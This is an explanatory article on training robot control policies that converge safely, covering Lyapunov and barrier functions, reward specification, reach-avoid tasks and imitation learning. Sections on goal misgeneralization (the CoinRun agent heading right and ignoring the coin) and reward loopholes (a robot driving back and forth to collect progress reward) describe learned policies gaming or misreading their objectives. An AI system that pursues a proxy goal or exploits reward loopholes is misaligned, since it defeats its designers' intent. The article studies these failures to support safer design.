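# Training control policies that reach their goals safely and adapt to unforeseen events

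## What convergence, safety and unforeseen events mean for a learned policy

A control policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Robots, cars and spacecraft all use such policies. An engineer can derive one from the equations that govern the machine, or train a neural network using examples of good control or a score for the results. Trained policies are often fast and efficient. But training alone does not prove that the machine will reach its goal or stay safe on the way, and both are less certain when something happens that was not in the training data.

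*Efficient and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Critical Robotic Systems* (Sprague, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH), is about machines whose functioning determines whether a mission succeeds and whether people or their surroundings are harmed. It reduces these concerns to two properties. Convergence means that the system's state goes to a desired region, and safety means that the state avoids unsafe regions.

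### A cart, a pole and a policy

A cart runs on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. The pole hangs down, and the task is to swing it upright and hold it there by pushing the cart left and right. Sprague, Izzo and Ögren (2019), in *Learning Dynamic-Objective Policies from a Class of Optimal Trajectories*, describe the machine with four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ from upright and angular velocity ω. These four numbers are the state. The action is a single number u between −1 and 1, the push. The dynamics are the equations that turn a state and an action into motion, here in scaled units (a dot marks a rate of change):

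ẋ = v,  v̇ = u,  θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = sin θ − u cos θ

The push changes the cart's velocity directly. It acts on the pole only through the factor cos θ, so it has no effect on a horizontal pole. Gravity, the sin θ term, always pulls the pole away from upright.

A policy for this machine takes in the four numbers and returns a push. It does this again at every moment, unlike a stored list of pushes, which the machine would replay whatever happened. Control engineers call this constant correction "feedback", and *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) describes it as perhaps the most important principle in their field.

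Imitation learning trains the policy on an expert's demonstrations, which are pairs of states and actions. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to the expert's action in each state. The expert can be an optimiser instead of a person. In *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, Sprague and Ögren (2018) computed mathematically optimal swing-ups and trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 50 units, on 354,918 state-action pairs, keeping a tenth of the data for testing. The mean squared error was about 0.0021 on the training data and 0.0023 on the test data, so the network imitated the optimiser almost as well on pairs outside its training set.

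Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, the designer's reward function returns a number after each step (say, one point for every moment the pole stands upright), and training shifts the policy towards actions that earn more in total. Sprague and colleagues say this approach has worked on systems that behave partly at random, but note that training sometimes fails to converge and is sensitive to the choice of reward. Imitation needs fewer samples, provided that good demonstrations exist or can be produced.

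### Convergence and safety

For the cart, the goal set (the states in which the task counts as done) is a small region around "upright, at rest, in the middle of the track". A region makes more sense than a single point because no real machine reaches a point exactly. The unsafe set might contain every state in which the cart has run past the end of the track.

Sprague and Ögren define these ideas precisely. A controller is safe for a given set of starting states if the state never enters the unsafe set from any of them. It converges if there is a single deadline before which the state reaches the goal set from every starting state in a given region, called a region of attraction. A hundred successful swing-ups in a row do not establish either condition, because each must hold for every starting state in its set. Without a deadline, no finite trial could refute a claim of convergence, because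 the pole might still come up later. Some tasks also require the state to remain in the goal set. The pole must stay up, for example, but a delivery robot may leave the door after reaching it.

Convergence and safety do not imply each other. A cart that never moves is safe but never converges, and a cart could bring its pole upright after crashing through a barrier. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the distinction to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. Safety there requires that bad things do not happen, and liveness requires that good things eventually do. The paper argues that control theory had long given liveness far more attention than safety.

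### Encouraging a property and guaranteeing it

Sprague's thesis contrasts data-driven policies, which come from imitation or reinforcement learning, with model-based policies, which an engineer derives from the equations of motion. Data-driven policies can achieve convergence and safety more efficiently, but often only by "encouraging" these properties, which means that training makes them more likely without proving them. Model-based policies can often be given a formal guarantee, which is a proof under stated assumptions.

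In the 2018 cart simulations, the learned controller swung the pole up in 10.253 seconds, close to the best possible time of 10.249 seconds. A model-based controller from the control literature took 20.161 seconds and used more than twice the total push. However, the model-based controller is proven, under the equations above, to bring the pole upright from any starting state, with a limit on how far the cart will stray. That limit is generous. With a maximum push of 1, it is about 41 units of track, while the learned controller began its swing-up by moving the cart about one unit to the left. The learned controller has a low average error instead of a proof. Because that average is taken over sampled states, it doesn't show what happens far from the samples, and it can hide weak spots even among them. Sprague and Ögren found that the network performed poorly very close to the upright position,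 so their learned controller hands the last stretch over to the model-based one.

The main question in Sprague's thesis is how to combine the two sorts of policy so that the whole is efficient and still has a proof. Sprague's answer uses behaviour trees, a modular way of switching between controllers. The thesis also presents a way to synthesise data-driven policies that "encourage convergence and safety by adapting to unforeseen events". This second aim is more modest, since it is only to make convergence and safety more likely. It is also harder to define precisely, because a great many things can count as unforeseen.

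### Four kinds of unforeseen event

Sprague and colleagues mention that an unforeseen event may require a different objective or carry the state out of the region that the controller can handle. A change in the machine and a change in its surroundings are two further cases that deserve separate treatment.

| Kind of event | Example on the cart | What changes | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
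| Unfamiliar state | Somebody pushes the pole | The current state | A different action |
| Changed dynamics | The motor wears out | How actions turn into motion | A different action |
| Changed surroundings | A crate lands on the track | The unsafe set | Usually a different action |
| Changed priorities | The battery begins to fail | The objective, sometimes the goal set | A different aim |

A push is the only one of these events after which the four numbers that the policy receives still describe the situation completely. The right action is still a function of those numbers, and the only doubt is whether the network has learned it for that part of the state space. With a worn motor, the right action for the same four numbers changes, but a policy that receives nothing else must return the old one. The crate raises the same difficulty. If it stands 0.8 units to the left of the start, the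 learned swing-up, which begins with a move of about one unit to the left, will run into it. Training on the four numbers alone cannot prevent this while keeping the old swing-up for an empty track. The policy needs a further input, a memory of recent motion from which it can infer the change, or another component that intervenes.

A change in priorities can alter how a policy pursues its goal or replace the goal altogether. For example, a vehicle on the fastest route to its destination may suddenly have less energy than expected because of a battery failure or a leaking fuel tank. It can keep the same destination but switch its objective from saving time to saving energy, which Sprague and colleagues set out to handle. If the battery is low enough, the destination has to change too. Sprague and Ögren (2023), in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, give the need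 to recharge as a reason to abandon a task that is still running normally.

The four kinds overlap. A weak battery may also weaken the motor, which changes the dynamics along with the priorities. A change in the surroundings calls for a different aim if it makes the goal or the machine's location unsafe. Ögren and Sprague give the example of a robot that is fetching an object when the fire alarm goes off. The robot has to leave the building, and a better grasp will not help. They also point out that surprises can be welcome. If somebody else has already put the object in its place, the robot should stop.

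### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

To prove convergence by following every trajectory would be hopeless, since there are infinitely many. A Lyapunov function gets round this. It is a measure of distance from the goal that must fall along every trajectory, and one can check the fall state by state without solving the equations of motion. With the goal at x = 0, a function V qualifies if

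V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 for every other x.

Consider a system with a single position x on a line and its goal at x = 0. If the policy and the dynamics together give ẋ = −x, the system moves towards the goal at a speed equal to its distance from it. For V = x², this gives V̇ = 2xẋ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the goal, so the system converges from any starting point.

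Often V decreases in only part of the state space. *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake's MIT lecture notes (2024), gives the example ẋ = −x + x³. The same V now gives V̇ = −2x² + 2x⁴, which is negative only while x lies between −1 and 1. The system converges if it starts inside this interval, called the region of attraction, and diverges if it starts outside. A push that carries the state out of the region is an example of an unforeseen event.

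For the cart and pole, Tedrake bases V on energy rather than squared distance to the goal, because the pole has to swing back and forth, sometimes moving away from the goal, before it can stand. His V is half the squared difference between the pole's current energy and the energy it would have at rest upright, and his controller ensures that V never rises. This shows only that the pole reaches the right energy. It may still swing through the top and around again, so a second controller has to catch it there.

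Safety needs a different kind of function. One could use a Lyapunov function for it, by showing that the system never leaves some region around the goal, but Ames and colleagues object that this is too strict: it would also forbid the system to leave any smaller region around the goal once inside. A barrier function asks for less. It is a function h that is non-negative in a safe region and that the controller keeps from falling below zero. The condition is

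ḣ ≥ −αh, with α a positive constant

The safety condition is ḣ ≥ −αh, though Ames and colleagues allow more general functions of h on the right-hand side. Suppose a wall is at x = 0 and h = x is the distance to it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the policy sets the velocity directly, so that ẋ = u. The condition is then u ≥ −αx. With α = 2 per second, a vehicle may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second from one metre away and 0.2 metres per second from ten centimetres away, and at the wall it may not approach at all. Since h can shrink no faster than exponentially, it never reaches zero. Far from the wall, the condition barely restricts the policy.

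On the real cart, the action sets the acceleration, so a moving cart cannot stop at once and the barrier function h must leave room for braking. With a maximum acceleration of 1, a cart approaching the wall at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so during the approach h should be x − v²/2 instead of x.

### What a proof assumes

Each of these proofs depends on the equation for ẋ, which determines the sign of V̇ and the size of ḣ. If the equation is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the real system. Tedrake's example shows how a guarantee weakens as the model allows for more uncertainty. For the system ẋ = −x + ax³ with a = 1, V proves convergence from |x| < 1. If the engineer knows only that a lies between 3/4 and 3/2, the same V proves convergence only from |x| < √(2/3), about 0.82. Now fix a at 1 and add an unknown disturbance of up to 1/4 in either direction. The system may no longer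 come to rest at zero; with a constant disturbance of 1/4 it settles near 0.27. We can still prove that a system that starts within 0.82 of zero stays within that distance. Whether this counts as convergence depends on the goal set. The system still reaches a goal set that includes every position within 0.3 of zero, but it is no longer guaranteed to come within 0.1.

The wall example fails more abruptly. Suppose the policy approaches the wall at exactly the permitted speed, and an unmodelled draught adds 0.1 metres per second towards it. Starting from one metre away, the vehicle hits the wall after about a second and a half, although the policy has met the condition throughout according to its model. An engineer who had allowed for a drift of that size would have required a slower approach and kept the guarantee. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors can force a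 system out of its safe set, and note that the same condition then drives it back. This helps if the safe set ends some distance short of the wall, but it is little use if the set ends at the wall itself, because the vehicle has already crashed by the time it leaves the set.

Part of the thesis's contrast is now out of date, because engineers can sometimes prove convergence or safety for the neural network itself, although the same dependence limits these proofs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that treats the policy, the dynamics and the Lyapunov function V as one large formula and computes guaranteed bounds on it over a box of states. If the bounds show that V falls everywhere in the box, the check is complete. If they are inconclusive, the program splits the box and checks the pieces, tens of thousands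 at a time.

Even if V falls throughout the box, a trajectory could still leave the box and fail to converge. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) rules this out by finding the smallest value of V among the states just outside the box that the system could reach in one step. A trajectory that starts in the box with V below this value can never leave, so it converges. Such checks can take a very long time to compute. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that verification is co-NP-complete for a common class of neural Lyapunov functions, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

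So some learned policies now have proofs, and Sprague's qualifier "often" matters more than it did in 2022. However, the proofs still rely on an assumed model of the dynamics. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that requires a proof that a neural controller stabilises a quadrotor, but the quadrotor is modelled by a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of a real one. A successful proof applies only to this approximation. Extending it to the real aircraft would require a bound on the difference between the two.

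The four kinds of unforeseen event affect a proof differently. After a push, the proof still holds if the state remains inside the proved region. V jumps to a higher value, then starts to fall again. With a worn motor, the proof holds only if the engineer allowed for that much wear beforehand. A new obstacle or a new priority may leave the proof valid but useless, because h still measures the distance to the old wall and V the distance to the old goal.

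## Why a reward for task success is not enough, and what to specify instead

A proof of convergence or safety requires someone to specify a goal set and an unsafe set. Reinforcement learning can start with much less, such as a task-success reward that gives the policy one point for completing the task and nothing otherwise. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) note in *To Do or Not to Do* that imitation learning researchers have traditionally used a similar measure, counting how often a policy completes its task regardless of how well it does so.

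A reward for task success does not account for any harm the machine causes on the way to its goal or anything it does after reaching it. It can also fail to distinguish the goal the designer meant from other goals that would have earned the same reward in training.

### Two routes to the same place

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. The short route crosses a busy loading bay. The robot delivers its parcel on 90% of trips and hits somebody on the other 10%, which ends the trip. The long route goes around the bay. The robot delivers on 85% of trips, hits somebody on 1% and runs out of time on 14%.

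With a reward of one point per delivery, the short route averages 0.90 points per trip and the long route 0.85. If training works as intended, the policy will therefore take the short route and hit people ten times as often. The reward is zero for both a late parcel and a collision, so the two count as equally bad.

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty c for each collision. The average scores are then:

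| Policy | Average score per trip |
|---|---|
| Short route | 0.90 − 0.10c |
| Long route | 0.85 − 0.01c |
| Standing still | 0 |

The long route is better than the short one when c exceeds 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. It is also better than standing still until c reaches 85. Above that, the best policy is to stand still.

With a penalty of c = 10, one collision cancels out ten deliveries. Every choice of c implies such a trade-off, though few designers would want to defend one in public. The value need not be exact here, because the long route scores best for any c between 0.56 and 85. Adding a penalty for failing to deliver in time shifts this range, because a robot that stands still then loses points too. If that penalty is one point, the long route scores best for c between about 2.1 and 171.

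The range is narrower early in training. Suppose an untrained policy delivers on 10% of trips and collides on 50%. Standing still earns a higher average reward than this policy for any c above 0.2. A penalty that would favour the long route once the robot is trained can therefore teach it to stay put before it has learned to drive.

### How large a penalty has to be

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when a penalty for failure is as good as a ban. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that a system that can no longer avoid failing will fail within a fixed time T. Under these assumptions, with any penalty above a finite threshold, the best policy never fails from a state where failure is avoidable, and it collects as much reward as the best policy under a ban.

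The threshold depends on T because training usually discounts the future. A reward or penalty t seconds away counts for only e^(−t/τ) of its face value, where τ is the policy's planning horizon. A doomed robot may go on collecting up to R points per second before it pays the penalty. If a safe robot in the worst position can expect to earn nothing, the result of Massiani and colleagues reduces to

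p* = Rτ(e^(T/τ) − 1)

With R = 1 and τ = 10 seconds, a penalty of about 6.5 is enough if doomed systems fail within 5 seconds. If they can last 50 seconds, the formula gives about 1,474. A machine whose mistakes take a long time to cause failure therefore needs a very large penalty or a longer planning horizon. A very large penalty can make the robot explore too little, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

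Larger penalties do no harm in this theorem, but in the delivery example a penalty above 85 stops all deliveries, because the outcome of a delivery depends partly on chance. The robot can avoid all risk of collision only by standing still, so a ban on collisions would also stop all deliveries.

Most designers would accept some small risk, but Massiani and colleagues show that penalties alone are ill-suited to specifying how much. Suppose the robot may hit somebody on at most 2% of trips. The most successful policy within that limit randomly takes the short route on one trip in nine and delivers on about 85.6% of trips. No penalty makes this mixture the only best policy. If the penalty c is below 0.56, the best policy always takes the short route, and if it is above 0.56, the best policy always takes the long one. At 0.56, every mixture scores the same, including one that hits somebody on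 10% of trips. In this example, the designer can settle for the long route and lose about half a percentage point in the delivery rate. Where the loss would be larger, constrained reinforcement learning takes the risk limit itself as an input.

### Arriving and staying

A success reward usually stops at the moment of success. Control engineers distinguish three tasks by what each requires before and after that moment.

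| Task | Before arrival | After arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | No requirement | No requirement |
| Reach-avoid | Stay out of the unsafe set | No requirement |
| Reach-avoid-stay | Stay out of the unsafe set | Remain in the goal set and out of the unsafe set |

The reach-avoid set contains the starting states from which some policy can complete the reach-avoid task. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this set differs from the overlap between the states from which a policy can reach the goal and those from which it can stay safe indefinitely. A drone may be able to reach its landing pad by flying through a fire, or avoid the fire by staying away from the pad, but not reach the pad safely. Conversely, a car with failing brakes may be certain to crash eventually but still complete the task by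 crossing the finishing line first, because the task makes no demands after the line.

Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, measured how much the last column matters. They simulated an air taxi that has to hold its position at a drop-off point in wind, and a tractor that has to keep pace beside a moving combine harvester. They tested each machine from 1,000 starting states where, by their method's estimate, the whole task was possible. A policy trained only to reach and avoid got to the goal set safely in 98.9% of the taxi runs and 100% of the tractor runs, but stayed there in 0% and 73.5%, respectively. Policies trained for the full task succeeded in 93.0% and 99.3%. With a success reward given on arrival, the reach-avoid policy would have scored almost perfectly on both machines.

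The reach-avoid policy failed because it arrived too fast. The same paper gives a simpler example, a cart on a track. The goal set is every position within 1 unit of zero, so it is 2 units wide. The policy can accelerate or brake at up to 3, and a disturbance can push the cart at up to 2 in either direction. In the worst case, this leaves only 1 unit of braking, so the stopping distance is again v²/2, and the cart can stay in the goal set only if it enters at a speed of 2 or less. With no disturbance, the limit would be about 3.5. The goal set as written does not limit speed, so Chenevert and colleagues compute the states from which the machine can remain in the goal set, and train the policy to reach those instead.

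### A policy that learned the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels, an experiment that became the standard example of goal misgeneralization. The policy's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

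The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The policy still jumped over gaps and dodged monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the character went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. So the policy had learned something like "move right", which in training had always led to the coin. In control terms, it converged to the wrong set. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the policy keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

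Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the policy on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It collected 59.13% of the coins. A crude policy that only moved right, with random jumps, collected 55.50%, so the trained policy came across most of its coins by chance. The same paper reports 71.70% for a method that examines unlabelled levels from the new setting, proposes two candidate goals and lets a person choose between them. The method is proprietary to the company where the lead author worked, so the result is hard for others to check.

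More varied training helps, and at first a little variety seemed to be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that the policy improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere.

Later work was less encouraging. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal required different behavior. In one game, for example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so it might learn to go to the corner instead. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals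 in two of the games, and about 1% in the third.

The paper's explanation is that if the right and wrong goals call for different behavior on only 1% of levels, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 1% of the available reward. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so it may well stop at one that is 1% short. The paper proposes training on levels where the policy has high regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score on that level. A policy that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels appear more often in training.

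In most of the experiments, regret-based training needed fewer separating levels than ordinary training. It did worse in one game when the program had to estimate the best possible score from experience and got it wrong. It also needs at least a few separating levels, or a way to generate them, and a reward that is correct on those levels.

Predicting which wrong goal a policy will learn is also difficult. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour counted for more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a larger study with over 100 training sequences and 276 test environments, found that shape usually counted for more than colour. It also found that goals from a first stage of training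 could persist after a second stage with a different goal. The two studies used different mazes and objects, and a designer can't draw a general rule about colour and shape from them.

The CoinRun reward was correct because the policy received it only for getting the coin. A more careful description of the goal set would not have helped, because any accurate description would have fitted both the intended goal and the one the policy learned on every training level. The specification also has to cover how the goal may vary, so that training and testing include cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different behavior.

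### Writing the specification

The designer can begin by writing the goal set as a list of conditions on the state. "Parcel delivered" might become "within 0.3 metres of the drop-off point and moving at less than 0.1 metres per second". For a robot arm, Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the states in which the gripper is holding the correct object as the goal set.

The unsafe set should contain the harmful states, such as contact with a person. It does not need to include the earlier states from which harm has become unavoidable. Those states depend on the dynamics and have to be computed or learned.

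Next come the margin functions, which give the distance of a state from each set. For the cart on its track, with an obstacle that covers every position within 1 unit of −3, they are

goal margin: g(x) = 1 − |x|
safety margin: l(x) = |x + 3| − 1

The goal margin is positive inside the goal set, and the safety margin is positive outside the obstacle. At x = 2, the cart is 1 unit short of the goal set (g = −1) and 4 units clear of the obstacle (l = 4). At x = −2.5, it is half a unit inside the obstacle (l = −0.5). These numbers are more useful for training than a yes or no because they distinguish a near miss from a wide one. The choice of signs is a convention, and Hsu and colleagues use the opposite one, where a negative goal margin means success. Anyone combining code from two projects should therefore check that the signs match.

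Boxes are convenient for obstacles in two or three dimensions. If a box has its centre at p and sides of length L, the safety margin at a position s is the largest value, over the dimensions i, of

|sᵢ − pᵢ| − Lᵢ/2

For a box centred at the origin, 2 metres wide and 1 metre deep, and a robot at (1.5, 0.2), the two values are 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The larger value is the margin, so the robot is half a metre clear. Near a corner the formula understates the true distance, which makes it conservative. With several obstacles, the smallest margin counts, because adding the margins would let a large margin around one obstacle offset a collision with another.

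The goal and unsafe sets should not overlap, and it is worth checking the numbers that define them. *Fulfilling Formal Specifications ASAP by Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests its method on several simulated machines, defining each set as all states within some radius of a centre. For the attitude-control task, it lists a goal radius of 0.8 and an unsafe radius of 0.3, with the centres 0.2 apart. Taken literally, these values make the centre of the goal set unsafe.

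The same paper writes its tasks as formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time. A reach-avoid task with a time limit of 10 looks like this:

F[0,10](distance to goal centre ≤ r₁) and G[0,∞)(distance to hazard centre > r₂)

F means "at some time in this interval" and G means "at all times in this interval". The designer has to be exact about when each condition applies. If the G condition were placed inside the brackets after F, the machine would have to be safe only from the moment it arrived.

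When outcomes depend partly on chance, the specification also needs a probability. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) defines the task as finding the states from which the system can, with more than a given probability, reach the goal set within a time limit without entering the unsafe set first. This definition is sensible, but maximising that probability would still give the delivery robot the short route, which succeeds by this definition on 90% of trips, compared with 85% for the long route. Ruling out the short route requires a separate limit on the probability of harm.

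The disturbances need limits as well. Chenevert and colleagues treat the disturbance as an opponent that makes the worst push within its limits, so a policy that succeeds against it also succeeds against anything milder. Wider limits give more protection, but the policy can complete the task from fewer states.

A specification for the delivery robot might require that, on at least 80% of trips, it reaches the drop-off point at low speed within ten minutes and stays there until somebody unloads it. It must also hit a person on no more than 2% of trips. Both requirements must hold for any load up to 20 kilograms and any drop-off point in the building. If the figures for the two routes hold under those conditions and the robot waits as required, the long route meets this specification and the short route does not. The designer also has to state openly how many collisions are acceptable, and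 may well decide that 2% is far too many.

### Rules that depend on context

Some safety rules are hard to write as a set of states. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a jar of liquid. A spill is a serious danger in an older adult's home but may matter less on an industrial site. Demonstrations do not resolve this, because a person who never spills anything does not show where a spill would be tolerable or how much care is worth taking to avoid one.

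One option is to make the context part of the state. The unsafe set could then include any liquid on the floor in a home, but only a large spill in a factory. This works for contexts that the designer has thought of and the robot can recognise. In other contexts, the strictest rule is the safest default, although a robot that follows it will be slower and fail at its task more often.

Ahmed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining safety without reference to harm. Their "execution guarantee" requires a policy that starts within a certain region to achieve the highest success rate it is capable of. The definition applies to any task, and nobody has to list what might go wrong. But it covers only success, so a robot that always delivers the jar and always spills a little on the way could satisfy it.

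A specification will always miss some cases. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and then finds a vase there. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. More training on the same data cannot resolve this, so Plaut argues that the robot should recognise its uncertainty and ask for help.

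### When a success reward may be enough

A success reward still has advantages. It is easy to write and check, and it leaves little room for mistakes in how it is shaped. If a designer rewards a robot for every metre of progress but forgets to penalise it for metres lost, the robot can collect reward by driving back and forth. A reward given once, on delivery, doesn't have this loophole. Its main practical drawback is that an untrained policy may almost never receive it, and so has little to learn from.

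A reward for task success can also discourage harm without naming it, provided that harm always ends the task. In CoinRun, only reaching the coin earns a reward, and hitting a monster or lava ends the level, so a policy that hits either loses its chance of a reward. Armstrong and colleagues think their trained policy may have slightly outperformed the crude one because it learned to avoid monsters and lava, even though it received no explicit penalty for hitting them.

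The delivery robot shows the limit of this argument. Every collision ends its trip too, yet the short route still earns more success reward on average. The reward is adequate only if the most successful policy is also safe enough. A high success rate can establish this if harm always ends the task, because a policy that succeeds on 99.9% of trips can then do harm on at most 0.1% of them. At a success rate of 90%, it could do harm on up to one trip in ten. The success rate sets no limit on harm that does not end the trip, such as a spilled drink.

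## Collecting demonstrations that show how to recover from errors

A specification defines where the machine should and should not go, but an imitation-trained policy also needs actions to copy, which come from demonstrations. Competent experts make few mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few states in which something has gone slightly wrong and few examples of how to correct it. Demonstrations of recovery supply both. They help mainly with unfamiliar states, such as those that follow a push, and do little about a worn motor or a failing battery.

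### How small errors compound

Suppose a delivery robot drives along the middle of a corridor, and let x be its offset from the centre line in metres. At each step the steering shifts it sideways by u, so x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The expert would correct a fifth of any offset at each step, so u = −0.2x. But the expert starts in the middle and stays there, so every demonstration shows x = 0 and u = 0.

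A policy trained on these demonstrations copies them almost perfectly, with a constant error ε of 0.01, or one centimetre per step. Its response to an offset is another matter. If the policy steers by u = kx + ε, the demonstrations fit any value of k equally well. Writing e for the offset and ρ for 1 + k gives

e(t+1) = ρe(t) + ε

Starting from zero, the offset is ε after one step and ε + ρε after two. After t steps it is

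e(t) = ε(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(t−1)) = ε(ρ^t − 1)/(ρ − 1), for ρ ≠ 1

Policies with the same one-centimetre error on the expert's own states can drift by very different amounts. If the policy happens to respond to offsets as the expert would, ρ is 0.8 and the offset stays below 0.01/0.2, or 0.05 metres. If it ignores offsets, ρ is 1 and the robot is half a metre off after 50 steps. If it steers slightly outwards, with ρ = 1.1, the formula gives an offset of about 11.6 metres after 50 steps, and the robot would hit a wall one metre away at step 26.

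Compounding error also occurs when the actions are discrete, such as "left" or "right". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over T steps it can make up to T²ε mistakes, because it has T chances to go wrong and each mistake may cause others in up to T later steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes never led to others.

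This growth is quadratic, much slower than the exponential growth in the corridor. The bound is useless for most robots, though, because ε is close to 1 when actions are continuous. A policy can choose "left" exactly as the expert did, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off.

### Why a stable expert does not ensure a stable imitator

The expert in the corridor is stable, since its steering shrinks any offset. The policy can't learn this from demonstrations without offsets. A designer might hope to fill in a cautious default response, but there may not be one. The following system is adapted from an example by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*:

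x(t+1) = 1.1·s·x(t) + u(t), where s is either +1 or −1

An expert who knows s can cancel any error x in one step with u = −1.1·s·x. Demonstrations that start at zero stay there, so they contain no information about s. A learned response u = kx multiplies the error by 1.1s + k at each step. No single value of k shrinks the error for both values of s, because k must lie between −2.1 and −0.1 when s is +1 and between 0.1 and 2.1 when s is −1.

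This system is unstable if left alone, which might seem to be the whole problem. However, the main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns systems that are stable even without control. It makes the following assumptions:

- The expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic.
- The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all.
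- The learner has n demonstrations, doesn't know the dynamics and cannot experiment.
- The trained policy is smooth and depends only on the current state. Any randomness in it is the same in every state.

Under these assumptions there are families of problems in which a learner can match the expert to within an error proportional to εₙ on the expert's own states. Yet for every training algorithm, at least one problem in the family gives an error in operation, over H steps, of at least a constant times

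min(1.05^H · εₙ, 1/(ML²))

L limits how quickly the policy's action changes with the state, and M limits how sharply that rate can change. For H = 100, the factor 1.05^H is about 131. The theorem covers offline reinforcement learning as well as plain copying, because knowing the cost function doesn't remove the problem. It is a worst-case result and doesn't show that any particular robot task belongs to such a family.

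The proof uses two systems that are both stable without control. Their experts differ but act identically in every demonstrated state. Any linear policy that copies the experts in those states makes errors grow in at least one of the systems, in a direction the demonstrations don't cover. Applying no control would keep both systems stable but would not imitate the expert. In simulations of such a system, the policy's deviation in operation rose during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell, and random actions outperformed every learned policy.

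A further theorem shows that if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the factor becomes 2^H, whatever the policy or training algorithm. But another shows that plain copying avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. A designer can therefore do much to limit the growth by changing the data. Adding a stability term to the training loss can also help, but it requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the demonstrations may not supply.

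### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The designer first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then drives the machine, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. If the robot has drifted 30 centimetres from the middle of the corridor, for example, the expert labels that state with a shift of 6 centimetres back towards the middle. The designer adds the newly labelled states to the earlier data, retrains the policy on everything and repeats the process.

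In the guarantee for DAgger, the extra cost grows in proportion to uTε instead of T²ε, plus a constant. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. It is small when the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when a mistake is irreversible, and then the advantage over plain copying disappears. The ε in this guarantee is also harder to keep small, because it measures the best policy's error over all the states that the successive learners visited.

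The expert must be available throughout training, and a person may find it hard to judge the right steering angle without feeling the machine respond. A computed expert avoids this difficulty if it can run from any state.

The greater drawback is that a poor policy controls the machine during data collection. In the corridor, the learner with ρ = 1.1 will hit the wall unless somebody stops it. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) report in *DART* that, on a simulated humanoid, DAgger executed policies that earned 80% less reward than the supervisor. Ross and colleagues let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, which also avoids labelling states that a better policy would never visit, but a real machine still needs somebody who can intervene in time.

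### Disturbing the expert

*DART* instead leaves the expert in control and adds noise to the expert's actions. The noise pushes the machine off the path, and the expert corrects it. The data record the action the expert intended, without the noise. In the corridor, a nudge of 5 centimetres produces the label u = −0.01, which is enough to show that k should be −0.2. In the example with the unknown sign, a single nudge reveals s.

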